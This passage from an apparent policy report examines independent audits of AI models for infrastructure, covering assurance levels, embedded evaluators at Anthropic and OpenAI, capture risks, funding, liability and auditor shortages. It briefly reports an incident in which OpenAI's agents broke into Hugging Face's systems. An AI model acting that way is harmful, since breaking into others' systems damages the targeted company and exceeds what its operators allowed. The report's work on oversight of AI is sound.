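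| AAL-2 | More about risk across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The paper describes the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and pilots to make them possible and affordable. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where an auditor who wants to rule out deception needs independent proof of which model the company runs, what data it trained the model on and whether its records are complete.

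Under the paper's proposal, auditors could examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and could interview staff. The depth of their access should match the audit's scope and level of assurance. An interpretability audit could supply some of the evidence for any level, but it wouldn't by itself raise an audit from one level to the next, because a developer can mislead an auditor about much besides the model.

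The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and specialty endorsements. An interpretability endorsement, earned through blind trials, would fit this programme well. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke auditors' accreditation. For infrastructure, such a body could re-examine a random sample of certificates each year. A sector regulator could start doing this before a national body exists.

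### Evaluators inside AI companies

If a utility's assistant runs on a closed frontier model, the only outsiders with deep access may be evaluators invited by the developer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies embed such evaluators, giving them access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

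Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both distrusted the redactions, which Edwards expected to be a political and commercial matter. But Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. Auditors would find it hard to get that much access without some of the familiarity he fears.

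Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have offices and company hardware at Anthropic. The terms partly address the concern about capture, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and METR can publicly question redactions without revealing what they hide. METR had also already disagreed with the company. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. That is good evidence against capture, though METR wrote the review before its staff began working at Anthropic's offices.

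There is also evidence for the critics. METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced what they drafted, edited and redacted. This problem is subtler than friendship, and staying out of the office wouldn't solve it, because the developer could still decide not to invite anyone next time.

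OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four outside groups and narrower terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

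Only one of the four assessments centres on interpretability, and it looks the least like an audit. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, will analyse model internals during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms that make OpenAI's own researchers the main audience for the analysis, and compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire will publish some findings, and its work may well make the models safer, but a utility shouldn't treat it as an independent examination.

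AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets stricter terms. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues even after an unflattering report. It would allow only time-limited redactions that protect a few critical interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share funders and board members and have close ties to the industry. Those ties are a reason to have teams with different backers replicate important results, though the ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

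An infrastructure certificate shouldn't depend on work done at Anthropic's lowest tier of access, because Anthropic must approve that work before it is published. Even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, which could make activation patching awkward unless Anthropic provides an interface to the activations. A developer could reasonably redact architectural details from a certificate, but it shouldn't be able to redact the claim, the result, the auditor's access or the exclusions, because without these nobody can tell what the certificate means.

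### Who pays

The company under audit usually pays for the audit, and AB 1405 expressly allows reasonable compensation. Auditors who want repeat business may therefore be lenient. The Forum requires that payment not depend on the findings, which is a minimum, but a vendor can still hire someone more agreeable next year. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's policy proposals include a system for rating and assigning evaluators that would prevent vendors from shopping for lenient ones.

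The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a similar remedy in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

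The same arrangement could work for infrastructure. Vendors would pay into a pool, the regulator would assign a qualified team, and a second team would repeat perhaps one audit in ten. America's nuclear regulator already gets most of its budget from fees on the industry, but a power plant can't choose its resident inspector.

### Who is liable for a wrong certificate

A certificate shouldn't relieve the operator of responsibility for its own system. The auditor would normally owe a duty of care to whoever hired it, subject to any limits in the contract. National law determines whether the auditor also owes a duty to an injured worker or a customer who loses power, and such a duty is much less certain.

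Disputes over a certifier's liability can take years to settle. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certification bodies have no general duty to inspect devices, though they must act on evidence of a problem. In 2021, about a decade after the scandal broke, a French appeal court nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland liable to some patients. The dispute was largely about what TÜV Rheinland had undertaken to check, which is another reason to state precisely what a certificate excludes.

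An auditor that breaks California's new AB 1405 can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, but neither consequence compensates anybody. Under an early version of SB 813, another new California law, a developer with a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless a claimant proved otherwise. The digest of the enacted law contains no such presumption. The omission seems fortunate, because a clean interpretability audit is still too weak as evidence to justify shifting the burden of proof onto someone who has been hurt.

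Auditors need some protection, or careful ones may refuse the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, designed so that victims still have a remedy. A sensible version for infrastructure would protect an auditor who followed the filed plan and missed a fault, but not one who certified something the experiment hadn't tested. The paper also recommends that governments quickly settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. A small auditing firm couldn't pay for the damage from a regional blackout, so a regulator should require proof of insurance that covers this work.

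### How few people could do it

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could lead an interpretability audit, let alone those who have also worked on power or rail systems. The available figures are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six at OpenAI. Only three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident, and they had six days on site. Few of these people work mainly on interpretability. Illinois' audit duty will add to the demand for auditors from 2028.

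If a regulator required 200 audits a year, and each occupied a three-person team for two months, the audits would need roughly 33 teams, or 100 people working full-time. A third of them would have to be interpretability researchers willing to leave better-paid work at AI companies. Sharing audits between utilities would reduce the number of people needed, while updates and repeat audits would increase it.

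AI agents may eventually do much of the work, but their output needs checking. The three investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reports. Because the proficiency exam would test teams with their usual tools, it could measure whether newer agents do better. Until there are more qualified teams, a regulator could reserve the existing ones for models whose failure no independent safeguard would catch.
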